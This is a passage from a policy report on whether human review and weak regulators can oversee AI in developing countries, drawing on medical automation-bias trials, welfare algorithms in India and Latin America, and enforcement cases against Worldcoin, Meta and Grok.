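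Open models offer a more durable gain. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released models that anyone can download, and no supplier can switch off a copy that runs on a ministry's own computers. Local testers can examine it as often as they like. The ministry would still need imported chips, and the developer may keep the training data secret. Testers would also have to check how the model handles subjects that are politically sensitive in China, which matters if schools or news services plan to use it.

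Under the treaty, China has one vote in the Council, and the other members could outvote it. But money and staff may matter more than votes. Member states will contribute on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, but the organisation may also accept funds from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves. China is the host and the largest AI power among the members, so it will probably supply much of the expertise.

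Southern members could still use their votes to improve oversight, for example by adopting a standard that requires all suppliers, including Chinese firms, to open their records to the regulator of the country where their system operates. This would give small states some of the leverage that Dhar says they lack. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China became the first member to ratify the treaty in November. The Council cannot start work, and its members cannot vote, until two more ratify it.

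## Whether human reviewers protect people where reviewers are scarce

Ethiopia's data protection law, Brazil's AI bill and OpenAI's usage policies all rely on a person to check a machine's output and correct its mistakes. Advocates of building capacity first also want trained officials to do this job, but later and in fewer sectors. Research on how people work with software gives reason to doubt that reviewers catch most mistakes, even in countries with plenty of reviewers.

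### Why reviewers miss mistakes

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals on how people should oversee the algorithms that public bodies use. He uses "oversight" to mean case review, in which a person exercises judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. He concludes that people mostly cannot review cases reliably.

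Some of the 41 documents restrict only "solely" automated decisions and so have the same loophole as Ethiopia's law. Others let officials override the algorithm's advice, but overrides often make decisions worse. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. London police instead trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. Seven documents call for "meaningful" review by someone who understands the system, weighs all the evidence and can disagree with the result, but none defines the term precisely. Green also cites studies in which explanations of an algorithm's answer led people to trust it more even when it was wrong.

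Reviewers may also lack the time or the standing to object. Polish job centres once used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The foundation blamed clerks' lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief that the software was objective.

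Green thinks rules requiring human review can fail and also do harm. They make a flawed algorithm look safe to adopt, and when it goes wrong, a front-line official gets blamed instead of the managers who bought it. Chowdhury and Das make a similar complaint about AI laws that nobody enforces. Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human review works, and to win public approval before using it.

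That remedy requires people who can evaluate a system and a public body that can refuse it, and both are even scarcer in poor countries than clerks are. But Green would, by default, bar an agency from using an algorithm until someone has approved it. A government with nobody to assess welfare software would then have to do without it, which would protect applicants from the software's errors but also deny them any benefit from it.

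### What recent experiments add

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

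*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a notice from the Saudi university KAUST for a talk on the trial, describes the 14 points as a drop relative to unassisted physicians, but the trial had no unassisted group. Some of the gap may therefore come from the good advice the physicians missed rather than the bad advice they received. The notice also mentions an earlier trial in which AI training raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. Training seems to help doctors use AI well, but not to protect them fully from its mistakes.

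Wrong AI advice is harder to reject when its citations seem to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with citations and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician had been right and the AI wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if the citations did not seem to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. The difference is large, but it comes from only 48 cases.

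Results from two other settings were less encouraging:

- *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had medical experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, the expert switched to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one, so experts gave up a correct judgement for bad advice in about 7% of assessments. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent, but it did make them larger.
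- The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) studied 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

Better software also makes the reviewer's job harder. Suppose the software is right in a share $a$ of cases. A reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its errors but wrongly overturns a share $h$ of its correct results. Review improves accuracy only if

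$$(1-a)\,c > a\,h$$

If the software is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors adds 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. But a reviewer who also wrongly overturns 3% of the correct results loses 2.85 points, leaving accuracy lower than it would be without review. This may help explain why doctors working with AI did not consistently beat AI alone in three randomised trials that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises.

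Reviewers therefore need to know when to doubt an AI's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in using AI saw ChatGPT's advice on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's typical accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. A country with few specialists could afford such warnings more easily than a second doctor, although models with similar training may miss the same errors, particularly in languages they handle badly.

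### Reading X-rays where there is no radiologist

Many clinics must choose between a machine and nobody, a choice that laboratory comparisons between a reviewer and a machine leave out. Tuberculosis made 10.7 million people ill in 2024 and killed 1.23 million, according to *Bridging the analog divide*. More than 80% of people with the disease report no cough lasting over two weeks, so screening by symptoms misses most of them. A chest X-ray can find many of these cases if someone can read it.

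The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) advised that software may replace people in interpreting digital chest X-rays when health workers screen or triage for tuberculosis. The advice covers people aged 15 and over in groups for which WHO recommends screening. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence, and WHO (2025) has maintained it.

The software gives each image a score, and the health programme picks a threshold above which a patient goes on to further tests. A lower threshold catches more disease but sends more healthy people for testing. WHO had three evaluations, which covered different populations and settings, so it could not combine them into a single estimate and presented the accuracy of software and human readers as ranges. The products came from the Netherlands, South Korea and India, according to *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software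 versions*.

Later studies mostly favour the software. *The performance of computer-aided detection for chest radiography in tuberculosis screening* cites a study of 23,954 people in which five algorithms significantly outperformed experienced readers. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* reports a test of software on the stored X-rays of 93,319 patients from 39 county and township facilities in Yichang, a city in central China. The software flagged 229 of the 273 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, while the radiologists' original reports had identified 70.

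The Yichang comparison probably makes the software look better than it is. The radiologists had written routine reports, often for patients who came in with something else, and were not necessarily screening for tuberculosis. The detection rate also doesn't show how many healthy people the software flagged. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) note that there is little data on using the software to find cases in the community, where most undiagnosed people are.

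Even so, the software adds a check in a township clinic where nobody could read the image properly. A laboratory test can also correct the software's false alarms. Its misses are more dangerous, because a patient with a clear result goes home and no one looks at the image again. The country lacks the radiologists to read every X-ray twice, but a small team could recheck a few hundred "clear" images each month and lower the threshold for flagging an image if it found too many missed cases. This kind of system evaluation needs far fewer specialists than case review does.

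### Software that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, software reviews the clinicians' work. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and rarely have a senior doctor to consult. AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks the officers' notes as they type, but the officers still make every decision. The tool shows green for no concern, yellow for advice they can ignore, and red for an alert that blocks the screen until they acknowledge it.

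One officer, Njeri, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest during a visit and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri told reporters she would have missed it without the tool (Michigan Public, 2026).

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult, which Penda had assigned at random within each clinic. Outside physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But a week later, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other officers' patients, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. Two raters who saw the same notes often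 disagreed on whether there had been an error.

The tool had little effect on treatment until managers intervened. In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4%, which was not statistically significant, and officers left about as many serious problems unresolved as colleagues who never saw the alerts. Penda then coached officers individually, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and showed officers how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red alert still open fell to 20%, compared with 40% among officers who never saw the alerts.

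A later trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, focused on patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no significant benefit and suggests that any real benefit is modest. It also found no sign of harm, but it was too small to detect rare harms.

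The officers did write better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. The AI cost about four cents a patient and saved about 15 cents on antibiotics.

An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, at least 521 of which must have involved officers who did not fully follow the advice. Officers disregarded good advice more often than they followed bad advice, so automation bias was not the main problem at Penda. Penda added no incentives to use the tool this time.

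These clinics are also better run than most. Penda already audits its officers' work and gives them feedback, which leaves less room for improvement than in an understaffed rural clinic. But a rural clinic might lack the digital records the tool needs and managers like those who made Penda's officers pay attention to it.

### When software replaces the only human check

Whether AI adds oversight depends on what it replaces. An officer at Penda who would otherwise work alone gains a second opinion. Telangana, an Indian state of more than 30 million people, used software to replace visits by officials who checked whether a family was poor enough for subsidised food.

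The system, Samagra Vedika, combines records on pensions, land, vehicles, electricity and other subjects into one profile per person. Names and addresses are spelled differently across these databases, so the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person. It cleans the data, compares likely pairs of records on details such as name, address and date of birth, and treats a pair as the same person if their similarity passes a threshold (Amnesty International, 2024). A looser threshold finds more fraud, but it also makes the system more likely to attribute other people's property to someone who owns none.

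Bismillah Bee, the widow of a rickshaw puller, lost her food rations because the system recorded her husband as the owner of a car that belonged to a man with a similar name. The Reporters' Collective, which investigated the system with Al Jazeera, found that officials admitted the mistake and then gave another reason to refuse her. She had waited more than seven years for her rations.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice, according to People's Democracy (2024), the weekly of one of India's communist parties. It says several thousand of these exclusions were wrongful. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports about two million deleted cards since 2016. Neither figure shows how often the software was wrong, because some of those families were ineligible.

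The people excluded had to prove their own eligibility, which for someone like Bee meant proving that she did not own a car. Even then, officials often accepted the algorithm's result. In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancelled cards through field visits. The order restored a human check, but only after families had gone years without subsidised food. Applicants in Telangana could usually find an official to talk to, but officials willing to overrule the software were scarce.

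The state defends the change. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in its information technology department, told Al Jazeera, in an article republished by the Pulitzer Center, that in-person checks had been opaque and led to corruption. This is a serious point, since an official who can demand a bribe for a food card is also a poor safeguard. But the state has not published an error rate for the officials or the software, so the public can't tell which treated families better.

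Outsiders have had trouble examining the system. One of the reporters requested the files under India's right-to-information law but never received them, even after an appeal authority ordered the official to hand them over, according to another Pulitzer Center article. Public agencies refused other requests because a private company, Posidex, owned the technology. Amnesty spent 2023 designing an audit that would feed invented records into the general product behind the system and check which ones it matched. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say Amnesty was denied access, but Amnesty says the obstacle was the high price of the product. If so, a funder could have paid for the audit, though it would have tested Posidex's standard product and not the version the state uses.

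Other Indian states have built similar systems. Haryana's family database marked living people as dead, according to *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025).

### A model that scores children

People remained in charge of the decision in the Latin American child-welfare system that Eticas audited, but the findings show that they may be able to correct few of its errors. The system estimates which children are at risk, using 280 variables from seven official sources, including school and criminal records. Each month, local childhood offices in pilot municipalities receive a list of the children who score in the top 5%. For the audit, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's group analysed data on 3.9 million children in 2019 and 2020.

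The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family, although officials described the score as the child's risk of having their rights violated. The developers tried five possible targets and chose this one because the model predicted it best. Many mistreated children never enter such a programme, because the programme is full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore directs caseworkers to children who resemble those who entered these programmes in the past.

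The advertised measure of performance was also misleading. The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This means that, given one child who was later separated and one who was not, the model ranks the separated child higher 94% of the time. The score does not measure the share of separated children who end up above the alert threshold, which was 73%, so the model missed about one in four.

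Eticas found further problems that a caseworker with a single file could not have noticed:

- The model marked Indigenous children as high-risk more often than others, even though the developers had left Indigenous status out of it.
- It used 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. Having information on the mother roughly doubled a child's chance of a high-risk score, while information on the father was associated with a much lower one.
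- Children with a relative who had passed through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk score.
- The developers excluded children aged 16 and 17, and those without parental data, from training and testing, but the system scored them anyway.
- Scores rose as parents' education and municipal income fell. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that in practice the model detected poverty.

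Eticas recommended telling caseworkers the detection rate and what the model actually predicts. It also recommended recording Indigenous and migrant status only for evaluation, and using explicit rules for rare warning signs, such as a mother's drug use, which the model could not estimate reliably. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government followed this advice because the full audit remains unpublished.

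### What reviewing the alerts would take

The audit's figures allow a rough estimate of what human review would require if the system covered the whole country. About 3 in 1,000 children experience the event the model predicts, or 11,700 out of 3.9 million. The model flags 5% of all children and finds 73% of those affected:

| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,540 | 186,460 | 195,000 |
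| Not flagged | 3,160 | 3,701,840 | 3,705,000 |
| Total | 11,700 | 3,888,300 | 3,900,000 |

The share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{\text{detection rate} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{share flagged}} = \frac{0.73 \times 0.003}{0.05} \approx 4.4\%$$

A caseworker would therefore see about 22 false alarms for every correct alert. An alert counts as false if the child did not enter a separation programme, so some of these families may still need help.

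If a caseworker spends 30 minutes on each alert and has 140 hours a month for the task, one round of review takes 97,500 hours, or a month's work for about 700 caseworkers. The national scale and the 30 minutes are assumptions, since the system ran only in pilot areas. At five minutes per child, the work would take about 116 caseworkers, but five minutes is hardly enough to read a file. A three-hour home visit for each child would take nearly 4,200 caseworkers. Later rounds might need fewer people because many of the same children would appear on the list again.

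The model is still useful for setting priorities. A random 5% of children would include only 585 of those affected, so the model finds nearly 15 times as many. A government with 70 caseworkers instead of 700 could start with the highest-scoring children and probably do better than with no list. But the government should not claim that a person reviews every alert.

Assigning more caseworkers to the alerts would not help find the 3,160 children the model missed. They are about one in 1,170 of the children it did not flag, too few to find by checking files at random. Teachers, nurses and neighbours may still bring them to the childhood office's attention if the office keeps accepting their reports and does not treat a low score as proof that a child is safe.

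### The reviewers who work for foreign companies

Workers in developing countries also do a great deal of human oversight for companies abroad. Like the image labeller in Vilas Dhar's example, people in Kenya and the Philippines label training data, check models' answers or remove violent posts that automated filters have missed.

*Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Nairobi had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a safety filter. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, paid them about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama also moderated Facebook posts from Nairobi for much of sub-Saharan Africa. More than 180 of the moderators sued Facebook's owner, Meta, and its contractors in 2023, and Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that Kenyan courts could hear the case. A Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 moderators with post-traumatic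 stress disorder.

The *Washington Post* reported in August 2023 that at least 10,000 people in the Philippines had labelled data for Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. Of the 36 workers the newspaper interviewed, 34 said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled their pay.

People in these countries get less of this protection in their own languages. Reuters found that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts in early 2015, when hatred of the Rohingya minority was already spreading on the site in Myanmar. Internal documents reported by the *New York Times* in 2021 showed that the company earmarked 87% of its misinformation-classification budget for the United States, although North America had about 10% of its daily users. Facebook said the 87% figure was incomplete because it excluded third-party fact-checkers, most of whom worked outside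 the United States.

These figures are old, and newer ones are hard to find for most languages of the Global South. EU law now requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language, including Maltese. No comparable rule covers Amharic or Hausa, which have many times more speakers than Maltese.

This complicates the idea that the South lacks reviewers. Kenya has people who can judge a machine's output, but they work where someone pays for it, and their employers give them targets instead of authority. A moderator can remove a post but cannot change the rule or retrain the filter that keeps missing similar ones. Moving some moderators into a welfare ministry would require salaries, training in welfare law and the power to reverse a decision, but not a new profession. Radiologists would be harder to find because they take more than a decade to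 train.

### The evidence that would settle the question

Almost all the experiments on automation bias use written cases, volunteers and planted errors. The evidence from welfare offices in the Global South consists mostly of investigations of cases in which people were harmed, which show that review can fail but not how often it does. Better evidence would be fairly cheap to collect.

Telangana could send officials to visit 2,000 randomly chosen families whose food cards it cancelled. If 10% turned out to be eligible, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points either way. Ten percent of the 1.86 million cancelled cards would be about 186,000 families. To test Ranjan's claim that the old checks were worse, the state would also need a sample of decisions that officials made without the software.

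A ministry could test the reviewers as well. It could mix invented applications with known errors into the files of ordinary welfare officials, and randomly give some officials five minutes per file and others 30. Half of each group could be allowed to reverse decisions, and the other half only to refer them upwards. Researchers would record how many errors the officials caught and how many correct decisions they changed to wrong ones, the $c$ and $h$ of the earlier formula. The researchers would also need to follow a random sample of the children the model did not flag.

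Health studies need more participants because the most important outcomes are rare. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend their trial. A national health service could reach that many patients by introducing a tool in randomly chosen districts first.

The welfare experiment would be most relevant to the dispute over whether to legislate early. If officials with half an hour and the power to reverse a decision caught most of the planted errors, legislators would have good reason to enact a right to human review now, with a limit on caseloads. If they caught few even then, a poor country would do better to follow Green's advice and spend its money on testing welfare software before using it.

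## Whether weak regulators can enforce AI law

A right to human review does little if companies and ministries can ignore it. Chowdhury and Das argue that weak regulators cannot enforce ambitious AI rules, while advocates of legislating early expect courts and young agencies to enforce them with the resources they have. Enforcement records from Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Argentina partly support both sides. Authorities with few staff have stopped companies and police forces from using people's data in particular ways, sometimes within days. They have been much less successful at collecting fines or making companies change how their algorithms work.

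### Worldcoin in Kenya

Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It scans people's irises with a device called the Orb to give each of them a digital proof that they are human. In Kenya it offered people cryptocurrency tokens for their scans. Kenya's 2019 data protection law requires companies to register with the Data Protection Commissioner before processing personal data, and to assess the risks of sensitive processing before starting it. The High Court found that Worldcoin's companies had not validly done either (*Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others*, Kenya Law, 2025).

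The commissioner's office had already told the companies to restrict their processing in June 2022, but they replied that they would carry on. allAfrica's *Kassait* (2026) reports that Immaculate Kassait, who has just finished six years as commissioner, remembers some other organisations answering her office's letters with "Who are you?" The scanning stopped only in August 2023, when the government suspended Worldcoin and a judge granted the commissioner an interim order against any new processing, according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023).

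The final judgment came in a separate case that the Katiba Institute, which litigates on Kenya's constitution, brought that same month with four other organisations, including the national bar association. The companies objected that the groups should have complained to the commissioner first. Justice Roselyne Aburili rejected this because only people whose own data is at stake can complain to the commissioner, whereas the constitution lets anyone sue in the public interest. She also rejected the argument that the foreign companies should be dropped from the case because the groups had served the court papers on their agents in Kenya. She found that consent given in exchange for tokens was neither free nor informed.

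In May 2025 the judge barred the companies from collecting biometric data without a proper assessment or in exchange for cryptocurrency. She gave them seven days to delete the data they had, under the commissioner's supervision, according to the Katiba Institute. The commissioner's office confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026, as reported in Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans' Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). That was more than eight months after the ruling and three and a half years after the directive they had defied. None of the judge's orders required the companies to pay a fine.

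The case required a judge, five organisations with lawyers, and a regulator able to supervise a deletion. The missing registration and risk assessment were enough to make the scanning unlawful, so nobody had to work out how the Orb's software recognises an eye. Advocates of early law can fairly cite this as a duty that a weak state was able to enforce. But a court had to make the companies obey the regulator, even though the regulator already had a statute to rely on.

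The commissioner's power to award damages is less certain. In November 2026 a Kenyan judge set aside the office's award of 1.25 million shillings (just under $10,000) against a clinic over its security cameras, but left the office's order about the cameras in place. The office had not given the clinic a proper hearing, and the judge added that the law gives the office no express power to decide damages, according to *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* (Rijo, 2026).

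### Nigeria's penalties on Meta

According to People of Color in Tech (2025), three Nigerian regulators imposed penalties totaling more than $290 million on Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Private claimants later sued the company.

| Who acted | Amount | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection commission (FCCPC) | $220 million | A tribunal upheld it; Meta was negotiating a settlement |
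| Advertising regulator (ARCON) | $37.5 million | The Federal High Court struck it down |
| Data protection commission (NDPC) | $32.8 million | The commission waived it |
| A rights group and five users | $100,000 | A Lagos court awarded it; Meta can appeal |

The $220 million penalty rests on a 2018 consumer protection and competition law and on data protection rules. It followed a 38-month joint investigation by the consumer and data commissions. According to the law firm Templars (2024), the violations included sharing Nigerians' data without authorisation, discriminating against them, and tying services together. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2024) was impressed that one Nigerian decision combined consumer, data protection and competition law, while European authorities had handled Meta's conduct separately and with little coordination.

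In April 2025 a tribunal upheld nearly all of the decision and awarded the commission $35,000 for the cost of its investigation (FCCPC, *Violations*, 2025). WhatsApp said it would appeal and ask for a stay, Nairametrics reported. When Meta warned that it might have to leave Nigeria, the commission called the warning "a calculated move" to make the regulator reconsider, and pointed out that Meta had faced penalties in India, South Korea, France and Australia without threatening to leave (Nairametrics, 2025).

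Meta stayed in Nigeria, but by September 2026, more than two years after the original order, it had probably not paid the fine in full. The payment deadline passed in June 2025. Two months later, neither side would say whether Meta had paid anything, according to Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* (2025). In September 2026, Meta was trying to settle out of court after losing its first appeal, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

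The data commission's case came closest to oversight of AI. After a 17-month investigation, it ordered Meta in February 2025 to get users' express consent before processing their data for behavioural advertising. It also ordered an assessment of how Meta's algorithms affected human rights and Nigeria's democratic development. Meta sued, and they settled in October 2025. allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), a Premium Times investigation, compared the settlement with the original orders and found that the $32.8 million fine had been dropped. Meta promised only to use its "best endeavours" to keep improving its safeguards, to comply generally with its existing legal duties, and to pay the commission's lawyers.

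The commission defends the deal as a way to correct breaches without relying on fines. Meta has since begun supporting a two-year programme of public awareness, research and training for data protection officers. According to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026), the commission insists that the settlement leaves its powers intact. It can still act on future violations, but the agreement bars it from opening new proceedings on the matters it had spent 17 months investigating. The training may do some good, but a regulator that depends on a company to support its programmes has a reason to be lenient with that company.

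ARCON lost for more ordinary reasons. In June 2026 the court found that the agency had exceeded its statutory powers and denied Facebook's Nigerian subsidiary a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* (2026). Together with the Kenyan clinic's case, this suggests that some of the capacity regulators lack is quite basic, such as careful lawyers who can make sure a company gets a hearing, rather than machine learning engineers.

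The private claimants relied on Nigeria's constitution and its 2023 data protection law, and won within 254 days of filing. The judge held that accepting Facebook's general terms does not amount to agreeing to let Meta profile users for advertising, according to *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026). He ordered Meta to stop processing the claimants' data unlawfully and to file an affidavit within eight weeks showing that its Nigerian operations comply with the law. If the ruling stands, it will restore some of what the data commission gave up, but the claimants were awarded only $100,000, or 0.05% of the $200 million they had sought.

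### Brazil's order on AI training

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, acted against Meta before it had finished investigating. In late June 2024, Meta began applying a privacy policy that let it train generative AI on Brazilians' public posts. On 2 July, the authority ordered the company to stop, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it disobeyed. Brazil's 2018 data protection law allows such preventive measures where waiting could cause serious harm. The authority said Meta had not shown an adequate legal ground for the training, had explained it poorly, had made it hard for users to opt out, and was using children's data without safeguards.

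Meta complied and withdrew some of its generative AI tools from Brazil. The authority lifted the suspension on 30 August after Meta agreed to notify users, offer them and people without accounts a simpler way to object, and exclude the data of under-18s for the time being. Training then went ahead. The order paused training for two months and led to better terms, but it did not produce the rule many campaigners wanted, which would have required Meta to ask each person first.

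Meta had also paused this kind of training in the EU in June 2024, at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator. It resumed in May 2025, again with notices and a form for objecting. Ireland's regulator is much better established and got a longer pause, but in both places Meta was eventually allowed to train on the data of everyone who didn't object.

The daily fine can hardly explain why Meta obeyed, since a full year of it would have totaled about $3.3 million. Meta probably worried more that the authority would use its power to ban companies from processing data, because Brazil is one of Meta's largest markets.

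### Facial recognition in Buenos Aires

In 2019 the city government of Buenos Aires, Argentina, began running live facial recognition on public cameras. It could legally use the system only to look for people on a national list of fugitives. Two civil society groups, the digital rights observatory ODIA and the human rights organisation CELS, brought a constitutional challenge against the city. In 2022 the court ordered technical examinations, which found queries on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount.

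One judge suspended the system that April, and another declared it unconstitutional in September. The city had never set up some of the oversight that its own law required, including a special committee of the legislature. In 2023 an appeal court kept the system off until the city put the missing controls in place.

This case is the strongest evidence that a country can check an AI system without a specialised regulator. The court had no permanent AI staff, but it could order access and appoint people who knew what to look for. The case also shows why access sometimes matters more than complaints. People had no way of finding out that the police had looked up their names, so they could not have complained to an agency.

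### Stop orders against AI services in 2026

Enforcement against an AI model's output is newer. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. The governments used existing powers over online services. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access later that month, and Indonesia did so conditionally at the start of February, after Musk's social network X set out new safeguards in writing. The European Commission, by comparison, opened a formal investigation in late January.

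X had by then restricted the image tool in many places under pressure from several governments, so it is hard to say how much the three blocks achieved. Users could also easily get around them with software that hides their location. Still, the blocks show that a government with no AI engineers can act against a foreign developer within days. The same power lets it block a newspaper, which is a good reason to require a judge's approval before a block.

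Stopping a service can also hurt the people it serves. Gitonga reports in *Court blocks Rology operations over health data compliance failures* that a Kenyan court directed the government and health regulators to halt Rology's operations because of failures to comply with health data rules. Rology's AI-assisted platform sends scans to radiologists elsewhere. Kenya has few radiologists, so some patients may wait longer without the service.

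### When a company has reason to comply

In the standard deterrence condition, a company complies if the chance of a fine, $p$, times its size, $F$, exceeds the cost of complying, $k$. Nigeria's experience suggests adding $s$, the chance that the fine then survives appeals, settlement talks and political pressure. The condition becomes

$$p \times s \times F > k$$

Leaving still makes financial sense only if $k$ exceeds the company's profit in the country, $\pi$. The numbers below are invented, and all amounts are for one year.

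| | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the country ($\pi$) | $300 million | $10 million |
| Cost of complying ($k$) | $20 million | $4 million |
| Fine ($F$) | $200 million | $20 million |
| Chance of a fine ($p$) | 50% | 30% |
| Chance that the fine survives ($s$) | 40% | 40% |
| Expected penalty ($p \times s \times F$) | $40 million | $2.4 million |
| Profit left after complying ($\pi - k$) | $280 million | $6 million |

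The company complies in the large market because breaking the rule would cost it $40 million on average, while complying costs $20 million. It breaks the rule in the small market because its profit there is a thirtieth as large, but complying costs a fifth as much, since it has to write much of the same software and keep the same kinds of records for fewer customers.

The small country could raise the fine to $50 million, which would bring the expected penalty to $6 million and make compliance worthwhile. The company would still earn $6 million a year after complying, so it would lose money by leaving, but it could still threaten to leave. If hospitals and shops depend on its service, ministers may not want to risk losing it. If the threat cuts the chance that the fine survives from 40% to 10%, the expected penalty drops to $1.5 million, and breaking the rule again costs less than complying.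 Officials in the large country can ignore the same threat more safely because they know that leaving would cost the company $280 million a year.

Rich regulators also have trouble with $s$. By early 2026, Ireland's regulator had collected less than 1% of the roughly €4 billion in fines it had imposed since 2020, largely because companies were still appealing. Companies benefit from appealing because they keep the money while the case goes on.

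An order to stop reverses this, because the company loses business for as long as the order stands. In the small market of the example, a suspension would cost about $830,000 a month in lost profit, so after five months the loss would exceed the cost of a year's compliance. In the large market, it would do so in less than a month. This may be why Meta met Brazil's terms within two months but has spent more than two years contesting Nigeria's $220 million fine.

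Suspension works best against a new or optional service. Kenya lost little when the Orbs went away, and most Brazilians would not have noticed that Meta had stopped training on their posts. Suspending WhatsApp in Nigeria would have punished the people the regulator was trying to protect, since the app had more than 50 million users there, according to DW's *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million over data violations* (2024). A government could instead suspend one function, such as profiling for advertisements, and leave messaging running.

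### Staff and budgets

Ireland's data protection regulator had about 250 staff and a budget of about €28 million in 2024. South Africa has more than ten times Ireland's population, but its Information Regulator, which also handles access to public records, had roughly $5 million to $6 million a year in the early 2020s. Brazil's data protection authority began with staff on loan from other parts of government, and a presidential measure created 200 specialist posts for it only in September 2025. India's new Data Protection Board will have four members for 1.4 billion people, though it will also have some staff and will mostly decide cases rather than supervise companies.

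Comparing these figures by population exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Ireland's regulator leads the EU's supervision of Meta, Google and other companies with European headquarters in Dublin, and so in practice works for about 450 million people. The difference in priorities is clearer in Brazil's national AI plan. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, less than 0.5% of its $4.25 billion goes to oversight and governance. That is at most $21 million over five years, less than Ireland's regulator spends in one year.

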